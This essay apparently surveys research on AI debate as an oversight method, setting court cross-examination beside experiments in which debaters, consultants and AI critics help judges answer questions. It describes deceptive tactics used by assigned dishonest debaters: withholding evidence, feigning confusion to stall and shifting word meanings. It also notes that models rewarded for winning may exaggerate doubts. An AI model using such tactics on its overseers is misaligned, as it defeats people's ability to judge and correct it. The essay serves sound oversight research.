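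Explanations also help less when the judge has more to learn. Wentworth makes this point about software design, where a clearer display can help a user who lacks one idea but not one who must first master several others. In an essay on using AI models for alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that AI assistance could help average online crowdworkers evaluate new work in string theory. He is more hopeful about research that people can test by experiment or formal proof than about conceptual work that they can evaluate only by thinking about it. A missing control group is fairly easy to explain, so an opponent probably has an easier task in the harassment case than in many disputes between experts.

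### Advocates who want to win

The argument about incentives is older than AI debate. In *Courts on Trial* (1949), the American appeals judge Jerome Frank contrasted a "truth" theory of trials with a "fight" theory, which holds that a court discovers the facts best when each side fights as hard as it can. Frank objected that lawyers trying to win have reason to withhold or distort whatever would help the other side. Bankowski (1981), in *The value of truth*, calls Frank's chapter a "slashing attack" on adversarial trials and relates it to his wider concern that trial courts gather facts badly.

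Gross (1991), in *Expert Evidence*, explains why the problem is worse with experts. Only the people who saw a car crash can be eyewitnesses to it, and both sides can call any of them. An expert needs no previous connection with the case, so a lawyer can search a large pool for someone with a helpful opinion and a convincing manner, and pay that person to testify. Suppose that 95 of 100 specialists reject a theory and five accept it. If each side calls one specialist who supports its position, the jury sees an even split, even if both witnesses are sincere.

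Gross describes a lawsuit over a product's safety in which the expert witnesses disagreed, even though there was no such dispute in their field. Lawyers can also hire experts to keep them away from the other side, which is called "parking". An experienced litigator in San Francisco told him about organising a conference of the leading national experts on a subject, mainly so that none of them would work for the opposition.

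Lawyers can also influence the witnesses they call. The State Bar of Arizona's magazine describes a 2001 survey in which 49% of responding experts said lawyers had withheld relevant data from them, and 35% reported attempts to win them over to the lawyer's side. Experts with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. Money can affect research even when no lawyer is involved. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues' 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of those with drug company sponsors.

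The questions are as partisan as the choice of experts. Gross writes that a cross-examiner's goal is to advance a case, and that the traditional method is to ask leading questions and never let the witness explain. For example, a doctor who has testified that an X-ray shows a broken vertebra might have to listen while the lawyer reads aloud from articles on how hard spinal X-rays are to interpret. The lawyer can also take an opinion based on dozens of findings and suggest that each finding is inadequate, or magnify the uncertainty that any honest expert would admit. Gross thinks the strongest criticism of cross-examination may be that it discredits truthful and accurate witnesses too easily.

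He also notices that experts who appeal to their "experience" are harder to attack than those who set out their data and reasoning. A court should want the reverse. The harassment psychologist exposes a weakness by publishing her design, whereas a consultant who claimed to know from 20 years in practice how such material affects men would give the lawyer much less to challenge.

A court may also have no opposing expert. Gross examined reports of 529 civil jury trials in California in 1985 and 1986. Experts testified in 86% of them, and about a third of those trials had no opposing experts from the same general field. Criminal defendants often have even fewer resources. Edmond and San Roque, in *The Cool Crucible* (2012), note that the state has a near monopoly on many kinds of forensic expertise, and that defence lawyers frequently attack a witness's credibility or the handling of samples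 instead of the method. *Expert Witnesses, Adversarial Bias, and the (Partial) Failure of the Daubert Revolution* adds that stricter rules on admitting expert evidence do nothing about this gap in resources.

Much of this criticism concerns how courts work, and a different procedure could avoid it. Gross assumes that adversarial fact-finding is reasonable for ordinary witnesses but objects to using it for experts. In an AI debate, both debaters can be copies of one model, neither side can hire away the other's expert, and the rules can let each debater explain its answers. The honest debater can also tell the judge that most specialists reject the other side's view, though this helps only if the judge can confirm it.

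Other parts of the criticism do apply to debates between models. When a researcher assigns one debater to each answer, the judge, like a jury, sees an even split however one-sided the evidence is. A model rewarded in training for winning also has the same reason as a lawyer to exaggerate a small doubt if that persuades judges.

### Results that would separate the two sides

Critics and supporters can both explain a single wrong verdict, so comparisons across many cases are better evidence. Supporters expect judges to decide more accurately after a debate than after questioning one expert. A critic can accept this when the final disagreement is about something the judge can look up, such as a sentence in a text, but expect a smaller advantage when it is about an expert interpretation. If judges gained just as much from debates about interpretation, Brewer's position would be hard to maintain.

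Varying what judges know would test more directly whether an opponent makes up for their ignorance. If it does, judges with no training in research methods should gain the most accuracy from hearing an opponent, which would narrow the gap with trained judges. If the main limit is what judges can understand, as Wentworth believes, trained judges should gain at least as much, because they are the ones who can use the opponent's objection.

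An objection's effect on sound evidence also matters. Suppose that 70% of jurors believe the harassment study whether or not it has a control group. If, after hearing an opponent, 65% believe the version with a control group and 30% believe the one without, they have become more sensitive to the quality of the evidence. If belief in both versions falls to 45%, they have only become more sceptical in general, and doubt the sound study as much as the flawed one.

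The dispute about incentives depends partly on what opponents choose to raise. Researchers can count how often opponents press the decisive flaw and how often they attack something more damaging but less relevant, such as the expert's fee. Researchers can also train AI debaters to win and measure judge accuracy as the debaters improve. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, as Irving and colleagues suppose, accuracy should rise. If Frank's complaint also applies to AI models, accuracy could stay flat or fall while both debaters become more convincing.

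## What reading-comprehension debates showed

To compare a debate with a single expert, researchers need questions with known answers and judges who can't work those answers out alone. Several teams have met the second need by withholding a story from the judges. Their questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a collection published to test how well AI models understand long texts. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments), and the question writers read each one in full. Readers with plenty of time answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, while those with only 45 seconds to look at the passage could answer about half.

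*L-Eval* (2023), a later test for language models, reuses some of the questions. One is why a man called Syme accepted a mission with someone called Tate. The correct answer is that he thought he would collect a reward along the way, and one of the wrong options is that he needed a way back to Earth. Someone who hasn't read the story has no good reason to prefer either answer.

In the *hidden-passage task*, only the experts read the story, and that knowledge stands in for expertise. The judge sees the question, two answers, and whatever arguments and quotations the experts choose to provide. Most of the stories are science fiction from the middle of the twentieth century, so judges can't rely on general knowledge. Researchers still use this arrangement, for example in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), but the earliest debate experiments with these questions let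 the judge look at the story.

### Two studies that found no benefit

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to read the stories and argue for one of two answers. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger for a wrong answer because wrong answers are harder to defend.

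The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could look through the whole story. In one condition they had only the story. In another they also had the quotations that both writers had picked, each linked to its place in the text. In a third they had the story, the quotations and the arguments. The quotations improved the judges' accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. For example, on the questions whose wrong answer had passed both of the researchers' plausibility tests, judges were right 68% of the time with the story alone, 73% with the quotations, and 72% with the arguments as well.

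Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the writers had worked alone and never answered each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), new writers added a rebuttal to each argument. The judges were 16 people who had done well in a pilot. They again had access to the story, and had up to five minutes for each judgment. They chose correctly 75% of the time without arguments and 72% of the time after reading the arguments and rebuttals. Under a second pay scheme, which gave judges more reason to abstain when unsure, the figures were 67% and 65%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

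Bad writing doesn't seem to explain the result. When Parrish and colleagues graded a sample, the average argument scored above 7 out of 10, and most rebuttals responded to the argument they were meant to attack. The researchers concluded that debate was not a helpful format for reading comprehension.

### Taking the story away

Michael and colleagues then hid the story from the judge. They recruited 19 people to act as both debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six members of the research team. They chose questions that took more than a sentence or two of the story to answer, and that most hurried readers had got wrong but every careful reader had got right. The judge saw the right answer beside the most tempting wrong one.

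The two debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time and then took turns. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotation, which the software highlighted as coming directly from the story. A debater could lie about what happened in the story but could not fake a highlighted quotation. The quotations worked like the verifiable information in Milgrom and Roberts's model. A lone consultant had twice the space, so the judge could receive as much text per round as in a debate.

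After every round, the judge stated how likely each answer was, put questions or requests to the experts, and decided whether to go on. The judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who gave the correct answer 90% after continuing twice scored −0.25. One who said 50% and stopped immediately scored −1, and one who stopped immediately with 99% on the wrong answer scored −6.6. Under this rule judges do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. Each debater's score depended in the same way on the probability the judge gave to that debater's answer, without the charge for length. The scores decided places on a leaderboard, not pay.

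Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies, in which the judge faced a lone consultant. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0. Judges scored −0.89 on average in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. The consultancy average is lower than the score a judge would have received by answering 50% at the start and ending the session.

The ten-point gap is uncertain. If debate and consultancy were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time, and the data are compatible with a true gap anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. The team also started collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop consultancy until June, when the mix of participants had changed. After adjustment for differences between judges, the result was only just statistically significant. On its own, it would be encouraging but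 weak evidence for debate.

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in place of the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of 87 AI debates and 80% of 76 AI consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. The likely reason is that GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, which left an opponent little to expose. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, but judges facing a dishonest GPT-4 consultant were right 87% of the time, more often than when GPT-4 was honest (74%). GPT-4 was also a weak opponent, since 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for the human debaters.

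### The same comparison with stronger AI debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got AI experts to perform better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. In their main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a copy of the model that could not see the story picked the draft most likely to persuade a judge. Every debate and consultancy lasted three rounds, with a 900-word limit in total. A program marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and judges were told to trust only the verified ones.

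The 21 human judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. In a separate test, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, so the wording of the answers hinted at which was correct. AI judges were less accurate but also did best in debates, scoring 76% there, 54% in consultancies and 48% unaided. An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%.

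The AI judges' 54% is barely better than chance. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, given by a member of Michael's team, Khan and colleagues' AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Since half of the consultants were dishonest, a judge that trusting can't do much better than chance. Part of debate's large lead with AI judges therefore reflects how gullible the judge was when it heard only one side.

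The human figures don't have that problem, and they match the ten-point gap in Michael and colleagues' experiment even though the experts were now machines. Many of the 953 judgments concern the same question, so they are weaker evidence than 953 independent judgments would be. But Khan and colleagues had also run smaller tests on other questions, with different prompts and models. In those tests, human judges reading debates between GPT-4 models scored between 86% and 92%, and debate led to higher accuracy than consultancy wherever the two were compared. Chance is a poor explanation for such consistent results. Khan and colleagues also found that accuracy in debates rose as the debaters became more persuasive.

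### Where the judges went wrong

Both teams went back through the wrong judgments and recorded what had caused each one, because a gap in accuracy doesn't show how an opponent helped. The table gives the main faults, as percentages of the wrong judgments under each procedure. One judgment could have several faults, so the columns don't add up to 100.

| Fault | Consultancy, Michael and colleagues | Debate, Michael and colleagues | Consultancy, Khan and colleagues | Debate, Khan and colleagues |
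|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52 | – | 74 | – |
| Honest expert used the evidence poorly | 20 | 46 | 13 | 67 |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 20 | 38 | 11 | 25 |
| A wrong intuition misled the judge | 24 | 29 | 3 | 5 |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent properly | 0 | 21 | – | 26 |

Michael and colleagues' percentages are based on few cases. If judges were right in 74% of 96 consultancies and 84% of 154 debates, they were wrong in about 25 consultancies and 24 debates. The 52% is therefore 13 consultancies and the 46% is 11 debates, so reclassifying a single case would move either figure by about four points. Khan and colleagues examined 161 errors, probably about 104 from consultancies and 57 from debates, based on their percentages. Their most common faults would then account for about 77 consultancies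 and 38 debates.

Under both procedures, the most common problem was that the judge never saw evidence that would have settled the question. The dishonest expert in a consultancy withheld it, while the honest debater in a debate failed to use it or used something weaker. Khan and colleagues found that honest debaters often didn't use a quotation from the story that clearly proved the right answer or disproved a claim by the other side.

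These faults can be compared by how often they contributed to a wrong judgment across all cases, including those judged correctly. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, a consultant who hid the evidence or an honest one who used it poorly contributed to 18 errors in 96 consultancies, or 19%. Poor use of evidence by the honest debater contributed to 11 errors in 154 debates, or 7%. The corresponding rates from Khan and colleagues' figures are about 19% and 8%. The two sets of rates are this close partly by luck, given the small numbers in the earlier study, but in both studies missing or badly chosen evidence misled the judge less than half as often when an opponent was present.

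How much an opponent would help outside these experiments depends on how often a lone expert is dishonest. Both teams made half of their consultants dishonest. If 48 of the 96 consultants in Michael and colleagues' study were dishonest, hidden evidence contributed to an error in 27% of the dishonest consultancies. If only one consultant in ten were dishonest, and those consultants hid evidence equally well, this would happen in about 3% of all consultancies. Honest consultants who quote badly would then be a larger problem than dishonest ones who hide evidence.

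An opponent helped judges less when they already had the evidence in front of them. In 9 of Michael and colleagues' 24 debate errors, the honest debater made a clear argument and the judge didn't take it in. In six, the judge stopped after one round. One of these judges had to decide whether a character in a story called "The Avenger" still had feelings about a man he had killed. After the opening statements, the judge gave the wrong answer a 70% probability and ended the debate, remarking that follow-up was unlikely. The honest debater had quoted a line about a tear running down the killer's cheek but never got to reply to the other side.

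Judges' confidence was an imperfect guide to whether they were right. In Michael and colleagues' debates between humans, human judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. Judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment were, if anything, too cautious. When they judged debates without asking questions, they were at least 75% confident in about two thirds of them, and they were right in 94% of those.

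### A quotation that only the opponent supplied

Michael and colleagues published transcripts for one question under all four of their conditions. In the story, "The Cool War", a Russian spy called Pashkov sells small arms to two Cuban agents in Stockholm, and the judge has to decide why. The right answer is that he wanted to use them as scapegoats for his own plans. The wrong answer, that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans, is tempting because Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

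In the human debate, the dishonest debater opened with that line, while the honest debater quoted the Cubans' arrest and their complaint that a Russian had framed them. The judge put 70% on the wrong answer. A round later, the judge put 60% on the right answer and asked the honest debater exactly how Pashkov had framed the Cubans. The honest debater replied with a sentence in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, on the seat of a stolen car. The judge then put 99% on the right answer and ended the debate after three rounds.

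The judge's question drew out the decisive quotation, but the judge could ask it only because the honest debater had already brought up the frame-up. Another judge, facing a lone consultant who defended the wrong answer, never heard about any frame-up. Over 11 rounds, that judge asked for a plot summary, the first and last 500 characters of the story, evidence of Pashkov's intentions, and what a debater on the other side would quote. The last is about as good a question as anyone can ask without knowing what is missing.

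The consultant answered that the Cubans are caught with arms and ammunition, and said it would be hard to build a case on that. The harassment psychologist could dodge a general question about weaknesses in much the same way. The consultant quoted the moment when Pashkov slips the invoice into his pocket, but never what he did with it. The judge suspected the consultant was hiding something but still put 60% on the wrong answer at the end.

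When copies of GPT-4 debated the same story, the one defending the wrong answer argued less cunningly. It quoted a report that the police had found the invoice in the stolen car, which was its opponent's best evidence.

### A judge who got there alone

Judges saw through 60% of the dishonest human consultants, so questioning a lone expert can be useful. One published success involved "Muck Man", a story in which doctors alter people's bodies to suit life on other planets. The judge had to decide what people mainly gain by becoming "changelings". The consultant argued for superhuman powers, but the right answer was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences.

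Each verified quotation carried numbers showing its position in the story. The judge noticed that the consultant had quoted a sentence about the advantages of changeling bodies up to position 844, and then a law about convicts starting at position 866, with nothing in between. When the judge asked for the missing words, the consultant supplied only some of them, including a remark that high pay had attracted few people. The judge insisted on the rest, and learned that "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". After nine rounds, the judge put 90% on the right answer, up from close to 50% at the start.

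This judge could see from the numbers where the gap was, so he or she didn't have to guess what the consultant was hiding. A juror listening to a psychologist has no numbers like these to go by. Michael and colleagues call the outcome atypical of consultancies, and they expect this kind of questioning to become harder when there is more evidence or the expert is better at concealment.

From their experience, the participants recommended that anyone questioning a consultant ask for the text around a quotation, or even for random parts of the story that the consultant hadn't mentioned. They warned that asking for evidence on the other side might not work. They advised dishonest consultants to simply say there is no such evidence, though they added that it can be useful to look cooperative.

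### Letting the judge ask questions during a debate

If judges often need an opponent to show them what to ask about, their own questions may matter less once an opponent is present. Khan and colleagues tested this by comparing debates in which the human judge read a finished transcript with debates in which the judge could comment or question either debater between rounds. Judges were equally accurate in both. When they repeated the comparison on 400 questions with AI judges and an AI model questioning the debaters, accuracy fell.

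Khan and colleagues were surprised, since a judge who can speak can steer the debaters towards whatever is still unclear. One explanation is that both debaters already had good reason to present their best quotations, so the judge was asking for things that would have come up anyway. This fits the error table, where only 5% of the wrong judgments in debates involved an honest debater who failed to address the judge's question, while 67% involved a poor choice of evidence. A judge who doesn't know which quotations exist can do little when a debater picks the wrong one.

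The test was limited because three rounds left room for only two interventions. Michael and colleagues had also tried debates without judge comments in their pilots, but dropped the idea. Judges stayed confused about basic points that nobody addressed, and honest debaters stopped too early because they overestimated how convincing their case was to someone who hadn't read the story. The debaters in those pilots decided when to finish, whereas Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds. A judge's questions may be most useful for showing an honest debater what the judge hasn't understood, rather than for exposing a lie.

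### Why the early studies found nothing

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why their result differed from that of Parrish and colleagues. Debates in the Michael study could always go another round, so a debater who lied had to expect a reply. The judges could also ask questions. Finally, they could not see the story, while Parrish and colleagues' judges could skim it and perhaps learn more that way than from two partisan arguments.

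Khan and colleagues' human judges reached 88% accuracy without asking any questions, so questions were not essential. Open-ended debates weren't essential either, since three rounds were enough, and AI judges were most accurate after only one or two. That leaves the hidden story as the most plausible of the three explanations, because judges who can check the text themselves have less need of someone to tell them what is in it.

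The teams also differed in what they compared: Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has quotations chosen by both sides, whereas Michael and colleagues tested whether two experts are better than one who may be hiding half of the evidence. Judges in the early studies who saw no arguments therefore already had much of what an opponent provides. In the first of those studies, the quotations improved accuracy.

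An opponent's choice of evidence helped judges in these experiments, and seen this way, the four results largely agree. The arguments around the evidence added little and sometimes helped the dishonest side. Khan and colleagues also gave AI judges only the quotations, only the arguments, or both. Judges did worst with arguments alone, because a dishonest expert could make things up. They did better with quotations alone than with both. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

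The results therefore also depend on quotations the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent an alternative story and the judge would have no way to find out. In court, documents that both sides accept as genuine serve a similar purpose.

### Missing facts and missing concepts

The judge of "The Cool War" was missing a fact and had no way to notice that it was missing. Once the honest debater quoted the sentence about the invoice, the judge understood it immediately, because planting evidence is a familiar idea from spy films. Most of the questions seem to be like this. *L-Eval* reports that paragraphs extracted from the text are enough to solve most QuALITY questions. Michael and colleagues removed the easiest questions, but their human debates still revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

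The juror in the harassment case may not know what a control group is for, so a quotation might not be enough. The hidden-passage task is therefore a good test of whether an opponent can bring out a fact the judge would not have asked for, but a much weaker test of whether an opponent can teach the judge why a fact matters.

Some of the errors suggest that debate loses part of its advantage when quotations can't settle the question. In 26% of Khan and colleagues' debate errors, the right answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required large inferences beyond the text. Parrish and colleagues noticed something similar when reading their writers' arguments. The writer with the right answer to a factual question could point to the relevant passage, while the other had to mislead or lie. The two sides looked more evenly matched on questions of interpretation, such as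 the mood of a story. A critic like Brewer would expect this, but the evidence is only suggestive without accuracy figures for each kind of question.

Other researchers have since tried debate without a hidden story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, and many of them already had opinions on the subject. They were right 70% of the time after a debate and 60% after a consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gave the debaters no text that the judges couldn't see and relied on the debaters being more capable than the judges. This made the judges more like a juror who can read every page of a study and still not see what is wrong with it.

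## Whether the opponent finds the flaw, raises it and gets an answer

Honest debaters in the hidden-passage task often left their best quotation unused, even though they had the whole story and knew which answer was right. Most opponents know less at the start. In the harassment case, nobody has told the employer's lawyer that the study has a flaw. The lawyer has to notice that it has no control group, decide that this is worth asking about, and get a straight answer from the psychologist.

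### Finding the flaw

Much of the evidence on finding flaws comes from AI critics. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries of short texts. In one example, the text describes a quiet king who does every job himself, and a summary sets the story in a medieval kingdom. But the narrator's last words name the king as "Minecraft Steve", so the kingdom is in a video game. A reader who skimmed the text could easily miss this, but would see the error as soon as a critic pointed it out.

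They then asked people to write summaries with a deliberate flaw that would be hard to detect, and asked other people to find as many flaws as they could. Reviewers who also saw eight critiques from a model caught the deliberate flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for reviewers working alone.

A reviewer with eight critiques on the screen might also accept some that are wrong. To check, Saunders and colleagues asked the people who had written the flawed summaries to assess every criticism. These writers judged 71% valid when reviewers had help and 73% when they didn't. With help, reviewers made more valid criticisms per summary (0.96, up from 0.62) and, by those percentages, more invalid ones (about 0.39, up from 0.23). A judge who hears from such a critic gets more good objections and more bad ones, in much the same proportion.

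*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) examined critiques of computer code rather than summaries. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review code that ChatGPT had written. In one example, the user wanted a function that would open only files inside a folder named "safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether a file's path began with the folder's path, so files in a folder named "safedir2" would have passed too. CriticGPT pointed out the weakness and suggested a safer check.

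To test CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to add subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code, and told them to make sure that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one attempt out of three. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the bugs than human reviewers from the same pool, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. The researchers thought the human reviewers found fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because they sometimes didn't know the code libraries involved.

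CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than the human reviewers did. A critic that lists more faults is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include a false one. When programmers started from CriticGPT's reviews and deleted whatever they disagreed with, the edited reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and contained fewer invented ones. This remedy requires someone who can tell which bugs are real. These programmers could check by running the code, but a juror has no such test for an objection to a psychology study.

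McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, another reviewer read the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second reviewers rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% seems to exclude answers in which it found no problem. No one knew independently which answers were flawed, so persuasive but mistaken critiques could also have lowered some of the ratings.

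AI models have improved greatly since these experiments, but they can still miss many flaws when nobody asks them to look. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models on requests for recommendations, some based on a false premise. On 400 pairs of requests that differed only in the premise, the models noticed 49% of the false premises and wrongly objected to 0.55% of the sound requests.

How far a judge can trust objections like these depends on how common flaws are. If half of all requests contained a false premise, 99% of the models' objections would be correct. If only one in a hundred did, about 48% would be correct, because false alarms on the many sound requests would slightly outnumber correct objections to the few faulty ones. A model rewarded for winning arguments would presumably find more false premises and object to more sound requests.

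In an experiment that Kovera describes in her article for the Association for Psychological Science, she and two colleagues gave attorneys the materials of the harassment case. Some attorneys read about a sound study, while others read about one with a serious design flaw, such as the lack of a control group. Of the attorneys, 95% said they would ask the court to exclude the testimony, and the quality of the study did not affect whether they would. When they described how they would cross-examine the psychologist, they rarely mentioned whether her design could support her conclusion, and they questioned the design of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones.

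These attorneys had every reason to attack the study, and they did, but a juror couldn't have learned anything about its quality from the fact that they objected. The study's quality also didn't affect whether trial judges who read the same materials would admit it. However, the attorneys were only describing their plans, and a lawyer with a real case and enough money can hire a psychologist to read the study first.

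### When neither side says anything

A lawyer who finds the flaw may still choose not to raise it. Suppose the employer's lawyer notices that the study has no comparison group and considers asking how men behave without seeing the material. If the psychologist replies that earlier researchers watched 20 similar men and only three behaved in a sexualised way, the lawyer has helped her supply the comparison her study lacked. Asking about her fee is safer, because no answer can strengthen her evidence.

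American appeal courts tend to treat such silence as the lawyer's choice. Shooter and Cooper, in *A Case for Conceptualising Science Literacy for Lawyers*, analysed 785 decisions from 1992 to 2022 that cited reports on forensic science by the US National Academy of Sciences. Some of the cases involved bullet-lead analysis, which compares the chemical composition of bullet fragments. The Academy raised several concerns about the method in 2004, and the FBI stopped using it in 2005. A defendant named Berry later argued that this evidence had made his trial unfair. In 2010 the appeal court acknowledged that the evidence was questionable, but rejected his claim because vigorous cross-examination "would have exposed its flaws to the jury".

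That may be true of an able cross-examiner, but it doesn't help a defendant whose lawyer asked little or nothing. Shooter and Cooper cite the case as an example of deference to such lawyers. A lawyer may also have to raise a flaw without the best evidence for it. In a New Jersey case, the courts held that the defence could not use the Academy's 2009 report to question an expert about the limits of fingerprint evidence.

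Sometimes neither side would gain from telling the judge. Two refrigerator makers with the same defect have an obvious reason to keep quiet, but even a firm with nothing to hide may gain nothing by speaking. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson's 2006 paper *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* describes a commercial version of this problem. Suppose a hotel room costs $100 a night to provide. Hotels charge $80 and recover the loss through expensive parking and minibars, which naive guests forget to consider when they book. A new hotel could charge $100, offer the extras at cost and warn the public about its rivals. But a guest who understands the warning saves money by booking the $80 room, arriving by taxi and not using the minibar. The new hotel would be paying to educate its rivals' customers, so every firm may keep quiet even in a competitive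 market.

The comparison with debate holds only partly. Two debaters compete for one verdict, so Bob gets the whole benefit of explaining a fact that makes the judge doubt Alice's answer, such as the missing control group. But neither side has a reason to raise a fact that would hurt both equally, such as the error rate of a technique that two opposing forensic examiners both rely on. And if a researcher assigns the debaters two wrong answers, neither gains by telling the judge that the right one is missing.

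Two copies of one AI model may also say nothing about a flaw because neither has noticed it, and the rules of a debate can make this worse. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran at OpenAI in 2019, in which they told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest and therefore to accept any claim on which both debaters agreed. This rule is sensible if the honest debater is also well informed, but if both debaters have learned the same mistake from the same training data, the judge will accept it without hearing any objection.

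A different model might notice what a copy overlooks. *ACT as Human* (2025) compared the two as checkers of picture labels. In a collection of about 50,000 pictures, GPT-4o raised 2,805 false alarms when it reviewed its own work, while the best outside critic raised 2,692, or 4% fewer. In a collection of about 8,000 pictures of cars, the outside critic raised 13% fewer, 514 compared with 594. The comparison used whichever outside critic had done best on each task, so one chosen in advance might have had no advantage. False alarms also don't show directly how many errors both critics overlooked.

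Irving and colleagues wanted the same model on both sides so that the two sides would be equally strong. Using an outside model also gives up that equality, which matters if the outside model is weaker.

Choosing different critics doesn't help if none of them has the information needed to find a flaw. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), several specialised AI critics reviewed work in 522 sessions, and users still had to point out problems in 41. In some of these, the user had wanted something that the request didn't mention, and in others the critics lacked background that only a specialist would have. The critics probably missed more problems than this, since users overlook errors too.

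A critic may detect that an answer is flawed but fail to explain the flaw. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could tell flawed answers from sound ones with how well they could write critiques that identified the flaws. Their results suggested that the models could detect flaws that their critiques left out, and they found no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models. An opponent with this limitation could tell the judge that an answer is probably wrong without being able to explain why.

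### Getting a straight answer

Once an opponent has raised a point, the exchange should narrow until the judge can settle it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. A reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer walks through the calculation to argue that the value is right. The reviewer objects that one step relies on a code library that doesn't do what the programmer thinks. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the documentation. The judge can now check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

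The OpenAI debates were harder to narrow to a single point. Barnes and colleagues took questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky puzzles, because they wanted judges to face unfamiliar and confusing concepts. The honest debater argued for the right answer and the other for a clearly worse one. The researchers aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In the early debates, even very clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a question didn't reliably choose the right answer.

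One of the questions is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water. If the cube weighs 90 grams, it pushes aside 90 grams of water, which takes up 90 cubic centimetres. The cube is larger than that, and the rest of it sticks out above the surface. When it melts, it becomes 90 grams of water, which fills the space it had made, so the level stays the same. The bubble makes the cube float higher, but it weighs almost nothing, so it doesn't affect the result.

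In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater approached the answer in steps. After the two sides had agreed on a point, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly and its density varied. It would, by the same reasoning about weight. A bubble is only an extreme case of uneven density, so admitting this would have left the dishonest debater little to defend. The dishonest debater instead asked what varying density meant and whether the overall density was supposed to stay constant, then put a new question to the honest side. According to Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater was only pretending to be confused, to stall and regain control of the debate.

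The request for clarification sounds reasonable, and a judge who doesn't know the physics can't tell that the answer is the same either way. Barnes and colleagues found that judges had trouble tracking which questions a debater had answered, and that debaters often just repeated the most compelling part of their case. A dishonest debater could also control the debate by breaking the problem down in a misleading way and then making claims that were each true on their own. The honest side did worse when it spent the debate attacking that breakdown instead of presenting its own.

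The researchers responded with stricter rules. Each debater made an argument of two to four claims and could object to the other's claims. If a debater contested an objection, the next round dealt only with that objection, and this repeated until the judge had one narrow claim to decide. But each argument could be only 250 characters long, and short claims are often ambiguous.

A dishonest debater could change the meaning of a word depending on which claim the honest debater attacked. One argued that when air escapes from a melting iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. If the honest debater denied that the displacement increased, the dishonest debater could say that "the iceberg" meant the remaining ice, which does sink lower. If the honest debater instead denied that the water would spill over, the dishonest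 debater could go back to using "the iceberg" for the ice and air together. Explaining this switch took more space than the honest debater had, and judges found it hard to follow.

With AI debaters, the organisers can remedy this by saving a copy of a debater when it makes a claim and letting the opponent question that copy later. A court can't do this with a human witness. The copy has no record of the debate since then, so it can't choose the meaning that best answers the opponent's current attack. Barnes and colleagues called this cross-examination. It involves asking questions, unlike the other method of that name, in which Bob only points to a faulty step.

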